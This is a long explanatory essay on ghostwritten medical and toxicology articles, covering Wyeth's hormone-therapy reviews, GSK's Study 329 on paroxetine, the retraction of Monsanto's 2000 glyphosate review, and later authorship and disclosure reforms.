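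Later results were more favorable to the drugs. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* reports that a 2013 follow-up found no statistically significant increase in any adverse outcome among users who were in their fifties or within ten years of their last period. The commissioned articles therefore weren't wrong about every patient. They were also written at different times, with different evidence available.

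Speroff's article came out nine months before the trial's first results. He noted the lack of large randomised trials and called the findings on long-term use inconclusive, which was reasonable in 2001. His suggestion that doctors tell patients that hormone users have lower death rates was less justified, because without a randomised trial nobody could tell whether the hormones had helped or whether healthier women were more likely to take them.

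The claims about the heart were harder to excuse, because a 1998 randomised trial in women with cardiovascular disease had found no benefit. Two years later, a ghostwritten article under Mosca's name described "remarkable consistency" among observational studies in favour of a protective effect, though it acknowledged that randomised trials had not confirmed the effect and that a general recommendation was difficult.

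In 2002, Fillit signed an article on Alzheimer's disease. Oestrogen did not seem to help people who already had the disease, and the article cited this as a reason to start hormones "as early as possible after menopause". Later analyses of the Women's Health Initiative found that hormone therapy increased the risk of dementia.

After the trial, Wyeth's planners moved on to skin, sexual health and quality of life. A 2005 review, "Estrogens and the skin", declared "no conflict of interest and no source of funding", though Wyeth had commissioned it through DesignWrite.

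Fugh-Berman thinks the articles "almost certainly" contributed to millions of women taking hormones they had no medical need for. That seems likely, since Wyeth kept paying for the articles and its representatives handed copies to doctors. But she does not measure the effect, and hormone therapy was already popular in the 1980s, well before DesignWrite started work.

### John Eden's defence

John Eden, an Australian hormone specialist, defended himself at greater length than any other author. In a letter to Wyeth, Grassley (2008) cited the minutes of a June 2000 meeting at which Eden was mentioned as a possible author for a paper "questioning the role of progestins as a causative factor" in breast cancer. A Wyeth employee later testified that all the company's attendees worked in marketing. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *Researcher who regretted ghost-written HRT review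 has more regrets* (2010), Wyeth supplied the title and DesignWrite paid a freelance writer $3,000 for an 11-page outline. Wyeth's marketing department reviewed the outline before Eden saw it.

In the Center for Health Journalism's *Researcher regrets ghostwritten hormone therapy review* (2009), Eden said that the first draft drew on his own papers and talks, that the writers had no undue influence, and that he stood by the article. He also said he had probably been naive and would not do it again.

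His article reached the *American Journal of Obstetrics and Gynecology* on 9 July 2002, by his account a day before the first results of the Women's Health Initiative came out. He added the trial's breast cancer finding when he revised the paper. The abstract, published in May 2003, still said there was "no definitive evidence" that progestins play a part in causing breast cancer. This was arguably defensible, because a trial of two hormones together cannot show which one caused the harm. But it offered little reassurance to a woman deciding whether to keep taking Prempro, which contains both.

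Eden pointed out that the paper had gone through peer review. Pfizer, which bought Wyeth in 2009, made the same point about all the articles when it answered Fugh-Berman. Peer reviewers can catch unsupported claims, and some tried to, but DesignWrite drafted replies to them. The firm had also promised Wyeth to restyle a rejected manuscript for another journal within ten working days. The *Archives of Internal Medicine* rejected Eden's paper before the second journal accepted it and made it an Editor's Choice.

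Thomas Stossel, a physician at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, told Callaway that Fugh-Berman had confused ghostwriting with legitimate help from medical writers, who assist academics "just as speechwriters abet politicians". Some of the writers' work would fit that description, but a speechwriter works for the politician, while DesignWrite's client was Wyeth and not the academic. The Merck lawyer's comparison to a research assistant has the same weakness.

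The *PLoS Medicine* editors wanted journals to retract every article that the documents conclusively showed to be ghostwritten. The journal that published Eden's paper investigated it and told him in 2010 that it was satisfied the paper was not ghostwritten. He may have contributed enough to deserve authorship. But according to Grassley's letter, the documents show that a writer named Caron Pruiett completed the first draft, and the published acknowledgement thanks two other people.

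## Study 329: the long dispute over an antidepressant trial report

In July 2001 the *Journal of the American Academy of Child and Adolescent Psychiatry* published a clinical trial report with 22 authors. They concluded that paroxetine, an antidepressant sold as Paxil in the United States and Seroxat in Britain, was "generally well tolerated and effective" for adolescents with major depression. For more than fifteen years, critics have asked the journal to retract the article, and they still disagree with some of its authors about who wrote it.

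### The trial and its planned outcomes

Martin Keller, a psychiatrist at Brown University, led a group of academics who proposed the trial to SmithKline Beecham, now part of GlaxoSmithKline (GSK). The company paid for it and numbered it 329. *Restoring Study 329* (Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues, 2015) reports that investigators at 12 psychiatry centres in the United States and Canada enrolled 275 patients aged 12 to 18 between 1994 and 1997. They randomly assigned 93 to paroxetine, 95 to an older antidepressant called imipramine and 87 to a placebo, for eight weeks.

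A trial that measures many outcomes will often find a few that favour the drug by chance, so researchers specify in advance, in a protocol, which ones will count. Study 329 had two primary outcomes, both based on the Hamilton scale, which rates depression from 0 to 52. One was the average fall in score. The other was the share of patients who responded, meaning their score at least halved or ended at 8 or below. The protocol treated a four-point difference between groups in the average fall as large enough to matter clinically. It also listed six secondary outcomes.

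Paroxetine did not beat the placebo by a statistically significant margin on any of the eight measures. McHenry and Jureidini (2008), in *Industry-Sponsored Ghostwriting in Clinical Trial Reporting*, quote a company position paper from October 1998 on how to handle the results. The stated aim was to manage the release of the results "to minimize any potential negative commercial impact". The plan was to produce a conference abstract of the "positive data" and then a full article. A plaintiffs' law firm had paid McHenry and Jureidini to analyse about 10,000 pages of company documents and the sworn testimony of several people involved.

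### Who wrote the first draft

The company hired Scientific Therapeutics Information, which also worked on Merck's Vioxx articles, for $17,250. The contract allowed for six drafts. Only the company would review the first, Keller would join for the second, and two more people would join for the third. The remaining authors would get the fourth "for comment". Involving more authors earlier would have cost extra. In practice, some authors sent revisions from the first draft onwards, and there were at least eleven drafts.

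The title page of the first draft listed Sally Laden, who worked for the firm, as having prepared it for James McCafferty of SmithKline Beecham. The published article credited her with "editorial assistance".

Keller said under oath that his ideas had generated the first draft and that Laden had typed the words they discussed. Neal Ryan, the second author, said Keller had prepared the draft. Laden testified that she had written it alone and had not spoken to Keller until it was finished. Michael Strober, the third author, backed her account, and the title page is also consistent with it. In February 1999 Keller wrote to her, "you did a superb job with this", and enclosed "rather minor changes" from himself and two colleagues. Leon Speroff later used almost the same words of praise to DesignWrite.

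### From two primary outcomes to eight

Laden worked from a company synopsis of a clinical study report of more than 1,400 pages. The report clearly identified two primary outcomes, but her draft listed eight, and paroxetine beat the placebo on four of them. When lawyers asked her why the draft had eight, she said she did not know, and McHenry and Jureidini could not establish who was responsible.

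Rosemary Oakes, a company statistician, objected that the list would mislead readers. The drafters responded by changing the label "primary" to "depression related". The real primary outcomes returned only during peer review, and by McHenry and Jureidini's account, the wording even then made one of them look positive. McCafferty complained that the first draft played down serious side effects and wrote an extra paragraph about them. Someone, apparently inside the company, softened that paragraph just before publication.

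Oakes and McCafferty were listed last on the byline and were the only company employees on it. McHenry and Jureidini describe no comparable objection from the 20 academics. The people best placed to notice the errors were the sponsor's employees, because they worked with the data.

The company's public relations firm viewed the results less favourably than the authors did. One of its staff wrote that the study "did not really show Paxil was effective", and that this was not something to publicise. By the time the article came out, two more company trials in young patients had also failed to show a benefit. The company still sent reprints to its sales representatives in August 2001, with a memo about the drug's "REMARKABLE Efficacy and Safety". New York's attorney general estimated that American doctors wrote over two million paroxetine prescriptions for children and adolescents in 2002, according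 to Retraction Watch, a website that reports on corrections to the scientific record. Regulators had not approved the drug for either age group.

### The 2015 reanalysis

In 2013 a group of researchers called on companies to correct misreported trials and proposed that outsiders do it if the companies did not. GSK gave no sign that it would correct Study 329. Le Noury and six colleagues then reanalysed it, using the original protocol with its approved amendments, and published the results in *The BMJ*.

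| | Paroxetine | Imipramine | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients assigned | 93 | 95 | 87 |
| Average fall in Hamilton score | 10.7 | 9.0 | 9.1 |
| Patients who responded | 66.7% | 58.5% | 55.2% |
| Suicidal or self-injuring patients, 2001 article | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, company study report | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| The same, 2015 reanalysis | 11 | 4 | 2 |

Patients on paroxetine improved 1.6 points more than those on placebo, well short of the planned four-point difference. If neither drug worked, differences at least as large among the three groups would occur by chance about one time in five. The trial does not rule out a small benefit, but it gives no grounds for calling paroxetine effective.

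Le Noury and colleagues counted more suicidal patients partly because they included the weeks when patients were coming off the drug, and partly because they examined the events themselves rather than relying on the company's labels. The company's coding system had classed most suicidal events as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues concede that another team might classify a few of the cases differently.

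They also wanted to check the original forms on which doctors had recorded each patient's progress. GSK made about 77,000 pages available, but only through a remote desktop that showed one page at a time. In roughly a thousand hours, the team checked the forms for 93 of the 275 patients, mainly those who had dropped out, and found 23 side effects of paroxetine missing from the company's listings.

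Team member David Healy had been an expert witness against GSK, and his colleague Jureidini had done paid work for the plaintiffs' law firm. These conflicts of interest matter little for the findings on benefit, because the team's figures matched those in the company's own report. They matter more for the findings on harms, which took more judgement to count. The team coded the adverse events without knowing which drug each patient had taken and put its worksheets online.

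### The nine authors' reply

Nine of the 22 authors, including Keller, Ryan and Strober, rejected the reanalysis in a letter to news outlets. Healy (2015) reproduced the letter with a response in *Study 329*. The nine wrote that the academics, not the company, had added the extra outcomes. They said this was done before anyone knew which patients had received which drug, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale suited young people. They also said the article had reported the negative findings clearly.

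Investigators can reasonably add a scale when they doubt an existing one, but the protocol required them to file any change as an amendment, and they filed none for these outcomes. The company's report mentioned an analysis plan written before the unblinding, but GSK never produced the plan despite repeated requests. Even if the nine are right about the dates, favourable results on added measures could support only a cautious statement about possible benefit, and the article's conclusion was not cautious.

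Some of the nine had been more careful under oath. *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (Murgatroyd, 2025) quotes Ryan as calling the result a "signal" that needed support from later trials, and Strober as calling it "suggestive". George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who represented families whose children had died by suicide after taking Paxil, questioned the main authors himself.

The nine objected that the reanalysis used a newer coding dictionary for harms and ran no statistical tests on them, while it held benefits to a strict standard. The complaint about tests has some merit. Healy answered that no trial is designed to detect harms adequately, so the lack of a significant result is little reassurance. According to Murgatroyd, an FDA scientist, Andrew Mosholder, had in any case found in 2003 that the difference in suicidal events in Study 329 was statistically significant. The objection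 to the dictionary is weaker, because "emotional lability" is an odd term for a suicide attempt whichever dictionary is used.

The nine also denied that anyone had ghostwritten the article. They wrote that academics had initiated the study and that the report was "authored mainly by the academic investigators with industry collaboration". McHenry and Jureidini agree that academics initiated the study, but that does not establish who wrote the report. Strober, who signed the letter, had earlier backed Laden's account of the first draft.

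The article named Laden, so she was not entirely hidden, but it credited her with "editorial assistance", which understates writing the first draft. Healy calls that sort of acknowledgement a fig leaf. The article disclosed that the company had funded the study, but not that the company had hired Laden's firm to produce the manuscript.

### Attempts to correct the record

In 2012 GSK agreed to pay $3 billion to settle US civil and criminal charges, some of them over promoting Paxil for patients under 18. The government alleged that the company had helped prepare, publish and distribute a misleading journal article, the 2001 report. *Formal Request for MEDLINE/PubMed Reevaluation* (Murgatroyd, 2026) treats this as a criminal conviction for misrepresenting the trial. *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (Retraction Watch) describes it as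 one of the allegations GSK settled, which is the safer reading. In 2013 the company still denied that the article was "false, fraudulent or misleading".

The journal had already refused to act. Mina Dulcan, its editor in 2001, told the BBC in 2007 that she had no regrets about publishing the article. When McHenry asked about the company's part in it, the editors replied that without a specific accusation of fraud "it is not the role of scientific journals to police authorship". (Another journal has since retracted a review of Monsanto's weedkiller partly over undisclosed authorship.) In 2010 a later editor, Andrés Martin, consulted the authors, outside experts and lawyers and decided no action was necessary, but published no findings. The journal turned down further requests after the settlement and the reanalysis. In 2023 Peter Gøtzsche, the critic who wanted medical writers made authors,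 asked again with ten people who had each lost a child or spouse to suicide. The editor replied that the criticisms did "not merit retraction".

Meanwhile, other researchers repeated the article's conclusion. McHenry and Jureidini found 153 articles that commented on the drug's efficacy in the trial. Of these, 68 wrongly presented the result as positive and only 31 reported it accurately.

Murgatroyd then tried consumer law. In an amended complaint dated 8 September 2025, he sued the academy that owns the journal and its publisher, Elsevier, in the Superior Court of the District of Columbia. He had bought the article from the journal's website for $41.50 and argued that selling it was a deceptive trade practice. On 30 September the journal attached an expression of concern, a notice that an article may be unreliable. The journal wrote that people had raised concerns but did not specify them.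 Murgatroyd and Jureidini both attribute the notice to the lawsuit, and after so many refusals they are probably right. The academy would not discuss the timing.

Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reports that Judge Robert Okun dismissed the case on 24 March 2026 because Murgatroyd lacked standing, the legal right to bring it. The law covers things people normally buy for personal, household or family use, and Murgatroyd had not plausibly alleged that a journal article was one of them. Elsevier had also argued that ordering a retraction would violate its right to free speech. The judge did not decide whether the article was misleading, and Murgatroyd may file again with a different argument. At the time of the report, in April 2026, the journal had not finished its review, the expression of concern was still in place, and the article had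 not been retracted.

### Twenty-two authors and the power to correct

Much of the article's long author list reflected how the trial had recruited its patients, so its length may have done little to make the article safer, even though any author could have objected. Enrolment was slow, so the company had to add centres, and each brought more investigators. One became an author because he had "coordinated, recruited" at two sites. A colleague proposed another who had spent many hours on treatment sessions "in the hope of some acknowledgment". McHenry and Jureidini found no recognisable contribution to the text from at least ten of the clinicians.

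The company owned the data, and its contract with the investigators barred them from publishing without its approval. According to Murgatroyd, Ryan testified that none of the psychiatrists had the raw data needed to verify the article, although the article stated that all the authors had access. In a comment under Healy's post, McHenry recalls Keller testifying that he had not verified the data because he disliked reviewing pages of numbers. The two accounts differ on whether Keller could have checked the data, but both indicate that he did not. The ICMJE's current rule on data access is meant to address this problem.

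Suicidal events were particularly easy to miss in a group divided between centres. A psychiatrist who saw one patient become suicidal would not have known how many others on the same drug had done so at other centres. Lack of data is a much weaker excuse for the claim about benefit, because Keller's group had helped to plan the trial and anyone with the protocol could have compared its two primary outcomes with the eight in the draft.

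An author who objected would have had less leverage than Sandra Leiblum had over DesignWrite. If one of the less prominent clinicians had refused to sign, the paper would still have had 21 authors.

Nine of the academics, fewer than half, signed the reply to the 2015 challenge, and neither company employee did. At least one of those who did not sign had died. McHenry and Jureidini found no comments on the drafts from three of the nine, so these three may have done little to write the text whose authorship they were defending.

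Two of the nine had earlier had their own doubts. In February 2004, by Murgatroyd's account, Keller asked a GSK official why the authors had called the trial positive in 2001 if the company had judged it negative in 1998. In 2006 Ryan learned of four more serious suicidal events, all among patients on Paxil, and testified that the article needed an addendum, but none was published.

Any of the authors could have asked the journal for a correction, but only the journal or its publisher could retract the article. GSK attributed the article's conclusions to the "honestly-held views" of the investigators. McHenry quotes Keller as holding the company responsible for any misuse of the article to sell Paxil. In 2010 the journal told Jureidini and McHenry that it could not revisit a former editor's decision. Brown University, which employed Keller, told those who wanted a retraction that it takes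 questions about research seriously and does not comment on individual cases.

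## Monsanto's glyphosate review and its retraction after 25 years

In late November 2025 the journal *Regulatory Toxicology and Pharmacology* retracted a review of the weedkiller Roundup that it had published in 2000. Employees of Monsanto, which made Roundup, had apparently helped write the review without being listed as authors. Nobody had shown that its conclusion was wrong. The report on Study 329, by contrast, has received only an expression of concern, even though a reanalysis of the trial contradicted it.

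### What Monsanto's emails reveal

Glyphosate, the active ingredient in Roundup, is the world's most widely used weedkiller. *Safety Evaluation and Risk Assessment of the Herbicide Roundup* (Williams, Kroes and Munro, 2000) concluded that under present and expected conditions of use Roundup "does not pose a health risk to humans". Gary Williams was a pathologist at New York Medical College, Robert Kroes a toxicologist at Utrecht University, and Ian Munro a toxicologist at the Canadian firm Cantox Health Sciences International. They thanked Monsanto's scientists for "significant contributions to the development of exposure assessments" and named "key personnel at Monsanto who provided scientific support".

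Monsanto's staff described that support differently among themselves. The New Lede's *Citing “serious ethical concerns,” journal retracts key Monsanto Roundup safety study* quotes a May 2000 email in which Lisa Drake, a Monsanto government affairs official, praised seven employees for three years of "data collection, writing, review and relationship building with the papers' authors". She expected the review to become "the" reference on glyphosate's safety. The company planned to use it to defend Roundup and set itself apart from makers of generic glyphosate.

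In a 2015 email, Monsanto scientist William Heydens suggested that the company write another paper and add the names of outside experts. He wrote that this would keep the cost down because the experts "would just edit & sign their names so to speak". He added, "Recall that is how we handled Williams Kroes & Munro, 2000."

Heydens was in a position to know, since the 2000 review thanked him by name. But he was recalling events from fifteen years earlier in a single line, and "edit" could mean anything from correcting punctuation to rewriting whole sections. Drake's email supports his account of the writing, though she was also praising a companion paper on environmental effects. Neither email shows how much of the text came from Monsanto.

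*The "Monsanto papers" and the nature of ghostwriting and related practices* (2023) examined emails about three Monsanto review articles and a five-article journal supplement. It found clear evidence in only two cases that people not listed as authors had drafted the manuscript, and it found no outside author who had contributed too little to be listed. More often, Monsanto controlled the content in subtler ways, and the bylines understated its role.

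### Kaurov and Oreskes trace the citations

In *The afterlife of a ghost-written paper* (2025), Alexander Kaurov, a doctoral candidate at Victoria University of Wellington, and Naomi Oreskes, a historian of science at Harvard, studied what happened to the review after it was published. They traced it through the academic literature, the policy-document database Overton, and Wikipedia's editing history.

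The review was among the 0.1% most cited academic works on glyphosate. Citation counts vary by database. Web of Science counts 614, while Ian Shaw, a toxicologist at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, gave 1,311 in the Science Media Centre's *Glyphosate safety paper retracted after 25 years*. Kaurov and Oreskes report in Undark's *The Impact of a Ghostwritten Paper on the Fate of Glyphosate* that the vast majority of papers citing the review do not mention its questionable origin. According to WDET's *The Metro* (2026), hundreds of academic papers and dozens of government documents cite it without any caveat.

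Citations show that people used the review, but not that it changed their decisions. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) cited it in an assessment, but a spokesman told The New Lede that the agency had never relied on it for any regulatory conclusion. The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) said in 2017 that its experts had worked mainly from the original studies and raw data, so ghostwriting would not affect their assessment. EFSA's claim is believable because regulators can obtain data that other readers can't. The review probably mattered more to readers who couldn't check the data themselves. In 2024, seven years after the emails came out, Health New Zealand cited it in guidelines for public health officers as evidence that glyphosate has low acute toxicity.

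On 1 December 2024, three English-language Wikipedia articles cited the review. Some editors had tried to remove it or add a warning about ghostwriting, but others generally reversed these changes, arguing that Wikipedia's rules on medical sources required published criticism of the review's methods or findings, and that lawyers could cherry-pick emails. Kaurov and Oreskes call this a troubling interpretation of neutrality. e_mln_e and Bayer (2025), in *Is Wikipedia a merchant of (non-)doubt for glyphosate?*, reply that the same rules keep unfounded health scares out of the encyclopedia. The rules seem sensible, but they work only if journals deal with unreliable papers, and nobody at this journal was looking into the review.

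### Eight years without a complaint

Monsanto's emails became public in March 2017, during a lawsuit over claims that glyphosate had caused non-Hodgkin's lymphoma, a cancer of the blood. News outlets soon reported the ghostwriting allegation, including Reuters in *Monsanto Ghostwrote Cancer Studies of Its Own Weed Killer* (2017). *Medical school to examine whether professor published paper* (Cornwall, 2017) reports that Williams's college had not heard of the allegation until journalists called.

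One day after that report, the college announced that it had found "no evidence" that Williams had broken its rule against signing ghostwritten papers, according to an excerpt on the Genetic Literacy Project's website. A day is very little time to collect drafts and question people at another organisation, so the finding does little to clear him.

In 2018 three other glyphosate papers with Williams as an author received an expression of concern and long corrections, because the authors had not fully disclosed their ties to Monsanto or its involvement. The 2000 review received neither. Kaurov and Oreskes asked the journal to retract it on 25 July 2025, and the editors completed their investigation in a month.

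In Retraction Watch's *Glyphosate safety article retracted eight years after Monsanto ghostwriting revealed in court* (2025), Martin van den Berg, the co-editor-in-chief who handled the case, explained the delay. He said that the review came out long before he took over and that this was "the first time a complaint came to my desk directly". The journal could have acted as early as 2017, he said, but "two parallel information streams" had not connected.

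This may well be true of van den Berg personally, and Kaurov also believes that nobody had asked for a retraction before. It is a weaker excuse for the publisher, Elsevier. AFP's *Ghostwriters, polo shirts, and the fall of a landmark pesticide study* (2025) reports that critics wrote to Elsevier as early as 2002 about conflicts of interest at the journal and raised specific concerns about Monsanto. Elsevier told AFP that due process began as soon as the current editor learned of the concerns. Apparently nobody was responsible for checking whether widely reported court documents affected an article that Elsevier was still publishing.

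### The grounds for retraction

Van den Berg's main complaint was that Monsanto employees had apparently co-written the review without being mentioned in the acknowledgements. Monsanto may also have paid the authors for their work without this being disclosed, according to the passages of the notice that Nestle (2026) quotes.

He also objected that the conclusion on cancer rested entirely on unpublished Monsanto studies, although other long-term animal studies existed by 1999, of which he listed five. The authors had written that they knew of unpublished studies they could not obtain, but they did not say how hard they had tried to get them.

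Kroes died in 2006 and Munro in 2011. Van den Berg wrote to Williams, a retired professor, who did not reply. Williams's silence is not an admission, but it left the journal with no author who would explain which parts Monsanto had written.

Bayer, which bought Monsanto in 2018, maintains that Monsanto's involvement "did not rise to the level of authorship" and that the acknowledgements disclosed it properly. The acknowledgements did mention Monsanto's "scientific support", but that phrase is as vague as the "editorial assistance" in the Study 329 report, and few readers would take it to mean drafting the text.

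### The case for reversal

In July 2026 the *EXCLI Journal* published an editorial by Borgert, Abdollahi and colleagues (2026), *Retraction of the Landmark Glyphosate Safety Publication by Williams, Kroes and Munro*. Its 66 signatories call the retraction censorship and demand its reversal. Many are current or retired professors, and several edit toxicology journals. Others work for or have retired from Dow Chemical or consulting firms such as Exponent and Ramboll. Ten reported recent employment or consulting, legal or regulatory work linked to glyphosate or to parties with a possible interest in it. The other 56 said they had nothing to disclose.

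The lead author, Christopher Borgert, is a consultant whose clients have included Monsanto and Bayer. The signatories object that the Rockefeller Family Fund, which they link to litigation against industry, paid for Kaurov and Oreskes's study. Kaurov has disclosed the grant, and anyone with access to the databases can repeat the citation counts.

Borgert and colleagues argue that van den Berg identified no scientific error. The studies he listed belonged to other companies, so Monsanto could not have shared them, and the review disclosed that they were missing. This is a good answer to the suspicion that the authors hid unfavourable results, but a weaker defence of their sweeping conclusion. They should have limited their claims because they had seen only one manufacturer's cancer studies.

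The signatories also point out that later reviewers saw the missing studies and reached similar conclusions. In one of their examples, a 2015 review of 14 rodent studies, Helmut Greim and three co-authors found no evidence that glyphosate caused cancer. But Greim signed the editorial, and the review disclosed that one of his co-authors was a Monsanto employee. Another example, a 2016 report on the work of four expert panels, had Williams as its first author and needed a correction in 2018. Neither is very independent, and the assessments by EFSA and other regulators are much stronger support.

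According to Retraction Watch's *Publisher investigating two more papers on glyphosate safety over ghostwriting claims* (2026), the publisher Taylor & Francis is investigating Greim's 2015 review and a 2013 paper by Larry Kier and David Kirkland. Kirkland denies that anyone ghostwrote the 2013 paper, one of Greim's co-authors stands by the review, and Bayer calls the allegations "absurd". Heydens's email is weak evidence against either paper, since he mentioned Greim, Kier and Kirkland only as people whose names might go on a new paper.

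Borgert was less categorical about authorship in an Undark interview, *Christopher Borgert on an Infamous Glyphosate Paper* (2026). He said the Monsanto staff "probably should have been authors" if Heydens described events accurately, but he would not call it ghostwriting, because the review had acknowledged them. He also said he would expect a company to give outside authors written summaries of its studies. An experienced consultant might infer from the acknowledgements that Monsanto staff had supplied such summaries, but a public health officer probably would not.

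The signatories disclosed that they had used AI to assemble their own summaries into a rough first draft. The published editorial cited Retraction Watch's report three times under the author name "Mozart", the name in the report's photo credit. Two weeks later Borgert and colleagues withdrew the reference because its details were incorrect, but did not explain how the mistake had happened. A person could have copied the wrong name as easily as a program, but 66 signatories, internal reviewers at two journals and two outside referees did not catch the error.

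### Whether glyphosate causes cancer

The International Agency for Research on Cancer, part of the World Health Organization, classified glyphosate as "probably carcinogenic to humans" in 2015. Regulators including the EPA and EFSA disagree. The retraction does little to settle the disagreement, because the review mostly summarised studies that regulators already had. Van den Berg wrote that he was taking no position on it.

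Two of the experts consulted by the Science Media Centre welcomed the retraction despite their different views on glyphosate. Melanie Kah of the University of Auckland thinks it is less toxic than many other farm chemicals, while John Potter of Massey University wants tighter restrictions on it. But some readers will treat the retraction as a verdict on the chemical, as one commenter under Retraction Watch's report did, so a journal that retracts a paper over its authorship should state the reason prominently.

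### Retracting a paper for its authorship alone

Borgert and colleagues would rather have critics publish scientific rebuttals. A rebuttal could correct a false claim about glyphosate, but it would not correct a false impression of who had assessed the evidence. "Censorship" is also too strong a word, since people can still read a retracted article and defend its conclusion.

The false impression matters more in a review of unpublished company studies than in a trial report. If the wrong people sign a trial report, the data keep much of their value, and other researchers can reanalyse them. Readers of the review cannot look up the studies, so they have to trust that three outside experts weighed them independently. If the company that owned the studies also wrote the text, readers lose their main reason to trust the review, even if its conclusion is right.

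The journal could instead have added Monsanto's writers to the byline and explained who did what, a milder remedy that is preferable whenever a journal can establish the facts. Van den Berg had no help from Williams and should have asked the Monsanto scientists named in the acknowledgements, but according to the editorial he apparently did not. The signatories say these scientists could have clarified who did what, which is also a good reason to have put them on the byline originally.

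The available evidence supports retracting the paper for hiding writers more strongly than for naming authors who did no work. Heydens wrote that the experts would edit, and Borgert says people who knew Williams laugh at the idea of anyone putting words in his mouth. Even if all three authors had reviewed the text carefully, readers would have needed to know that the manufacturer had drafted it. The retraction was justified because the sources were unpublished and no author would explain the drafting. The same emails would be a weaker reason to retract a review if it covered published studies and its authors could show what they had written and checked.

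Retractions on these grounds will be uneven. John Ioannidis, a Stanford professor who studies the reliability of research, told AFP that there are probably many such papers but that they are very hard to find without litigation. Papers about products that attract lawsuits are therefore the most likely to be retracted. That is unfair to Monsanto in a sense, but leaving a known case unretracted would not help anyone find the others. In June 2026, van den Berg told Retraction Watch that the journal would not reverse its decision.

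## Authorship and disclosure rules in medicine, and what they changed

Medical journals had authorship rules well before Merck, Wyeth and Monsanto recruited academics to sign their articles. The ICMJE has issued guidance on authorship since 1985. According to Matheson, exposures of research fraud in the 1980s and 1990s shocked editors, who wanted real people to answer for every article. So they wrote criteria that limit who may claim authorship. A drug company that wants to keep its own staff off the byline can easily obey such criteria, and many later reforms tried to make up for this.

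### Listing who did what

Readers cannot see from a byline what each person contributed, so a guest author can go unnoticed among people who did the work. In 1997 Rennie, one of the *JAMA* editors who had defended acknowledged writers two years earlier, proposed with two colleagues that journals publish each person's contribution. Some journals now do, and the ICMJE strongly encourages it.

How much such a statement reveals seems to depend on the form that authors fill in. *Authorship Criteria and Disclosure of Contributions* compared 260 research articles that three journals published in 2002. The *BMJ* let authors describe their work in their own words, *Annals of Internal Medicine* gave them a list of codes, and *JAMA* gave them a checklist with instructions on which contributions qualify for authorship. By the authors' own declarations, 60% of the *Annals* articles had at least one author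 who did not meet the ICMJE criteria, compared with 21% in the *BMJ* and 4% in *JAMA*. The checklist may have deterred some guest authors, but the gap between *JAMA* and *Annals* seems too large for that to be the only cause. Many *JAMA* authors probably ticked the boxes they needed to qualify, since the instructions listed them.

*Honorary and ghost authorship in high impact biomedical journals* (Wislar, Flanagin and colleagues, 2011) surveyed authors whose articles were published in 2008. Journals that required details of contributions did no better in that survey than journals that did not, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Ghost guardians* (2011). Still, a contribution statement forces a dishonest author to make a more specific claim than a byline does. If a professor claims to have analysed the data, an investigator with the emails and files can check.

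### Registering trials in advance

In 2001, readers of the Study 329 article could not easily compare it with the trial's protocol, which named two primary outcomes. Companies could also leave an unwelcome trial unpublished. *Ghost Authorship in Industry-Initiated Randomised Trials* (Gøtzsche, Hróbjartsson and colleagues, 2007) started from 274 trial protocols that ethics committees in Copenhagen and Frederiksberg had approved in 1994 and 1995. Of those trials, 172 were either never begun, never completed or never published.

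Since 2005 the ICMJE has required researchers to register a trial publicly by the time they start enrolling patients. A 2007 US law required both registration and the posting of results. Matheson, usually a critic of the committee, credits it with driving this change.

Unlike most of the other reforms, registration lets outsiders check a paper without anyone's cooperation, by comparing the published outcomes with the registered ones. It cannot stop authors from describing a result too favourably, as when the trial 078 paper called Vioxx "generally well tolerated". It also does not cover review articles, dozens of which Wyeth paid for.

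### Industry's guidelines and the acknowledged writer

Industry also wrote rules for itself. Under the first Good Publication Practice (GPP) guidelines, published in 2003, drug companies were to apply the same authorship criteria to employees as to outside investigators, and to make clear their part in the analysis and writing. Gøtzsche and colleagues reported in 2007 that only six drug companies had endorsed the guidelines, along with 18 research and communications contractors that promised to recommend them to clients. Wager, who helped write the guidelines, explains in *What Medical Writing Means To Me* that they did not cover authorship and acknowledgement in detail. The EMWA therefore drew up a separate code for individual writers.

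Later editions address when authors join. *A guide to applying the Good Publication Practice 3 guidelines* describes an authorship agreement that sets out everyone's role, which all authors receive before work on the article begins. On DesignWrite's timetable, by contrast, the author first saw the article as a second draft. The current edition, *Good Publication Practice (GPP) Guidelines for Company-Sponsored Biomedical Research* (2022), also covers posters and plain-language summaries. Many drug companies now base their publication policies on GPP, so it has probably changed routine practice more than the early endorsements suggest. But the volunteers who write it include employees of drug companies and communications firms, and companies largely police themselves.

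Industry and editors now agree that authors should thank a hired writer by name. *Medical Ghost-Writing* quotes the EMWA's suggested wording, which names both the writer and the writer's employer. It also quotes a review in *Neuropsychopharmacology* that thanked Sally Laden, who wrote the first draft of the Study 329 report, for "editorial support in developing early drafts of this manuscript". This wording is more open than the "editorial assistance" in the 2001 report, but it still doesn't show whether Laden wrote the review's early drafts or only edited them.

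Gøtzsche and colleagues think another rule might explain some of the missing names. The ICMJE advises editors to require written permission from everyone acknowledged in a paper, because readers may take an acknowledgement as an endorsement. A writer who prefers to stay hidden can simply withhold permission.

The journal *Neurology* went further than the ICMJE. According to The Scholarly Kitchen, its editors decided to list as an author any medical writer who wrote the first draft or answered the peer reviewers. Under that rule, Laden would have been listed as an author of Study 329.

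### Matheson's "triple lock"

Until 2013 the ICMJE had only the first three of its present authorship criteria: contribution, drafting or revision, and final approval. Matheson, who had worked as a medical writer for 15 years, called them the "triple lock" in 2011 and argued that they served companies well. An academic who gave some advice on the design, made some revisions and approved the text had to be an author. Company staff who had done nearly everything else did not qualify if the academic had final approval, so the company could leave them off and say it was following the rules. A hired writer who had no part in the research did not qualify even with a say in final approval.

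Matheson wanted editors to scrap the formula and list companies and writers as authors if they did an author's work. A company that kept control of the trial data would have to be among the first three names, the ones shown in citations. One of its lawyers would also sign off a statement of who had planned, written and paid for the article.

Partly in response to such criticism, the ICMJE revised the criteria in 2013 to require that authors also agree to be accountable for the whole work. A clinician usually cannot vouch for the statistics, nor a statistician for the clinical judgements, but both now promise to make sure that questions about any part of the work are resolved. The ICMJE also tells research teams not to use the criteria to exclude colleagues, and to give anyone who contributed substantially to the research the opportunity to work on the manuscript and approve it.

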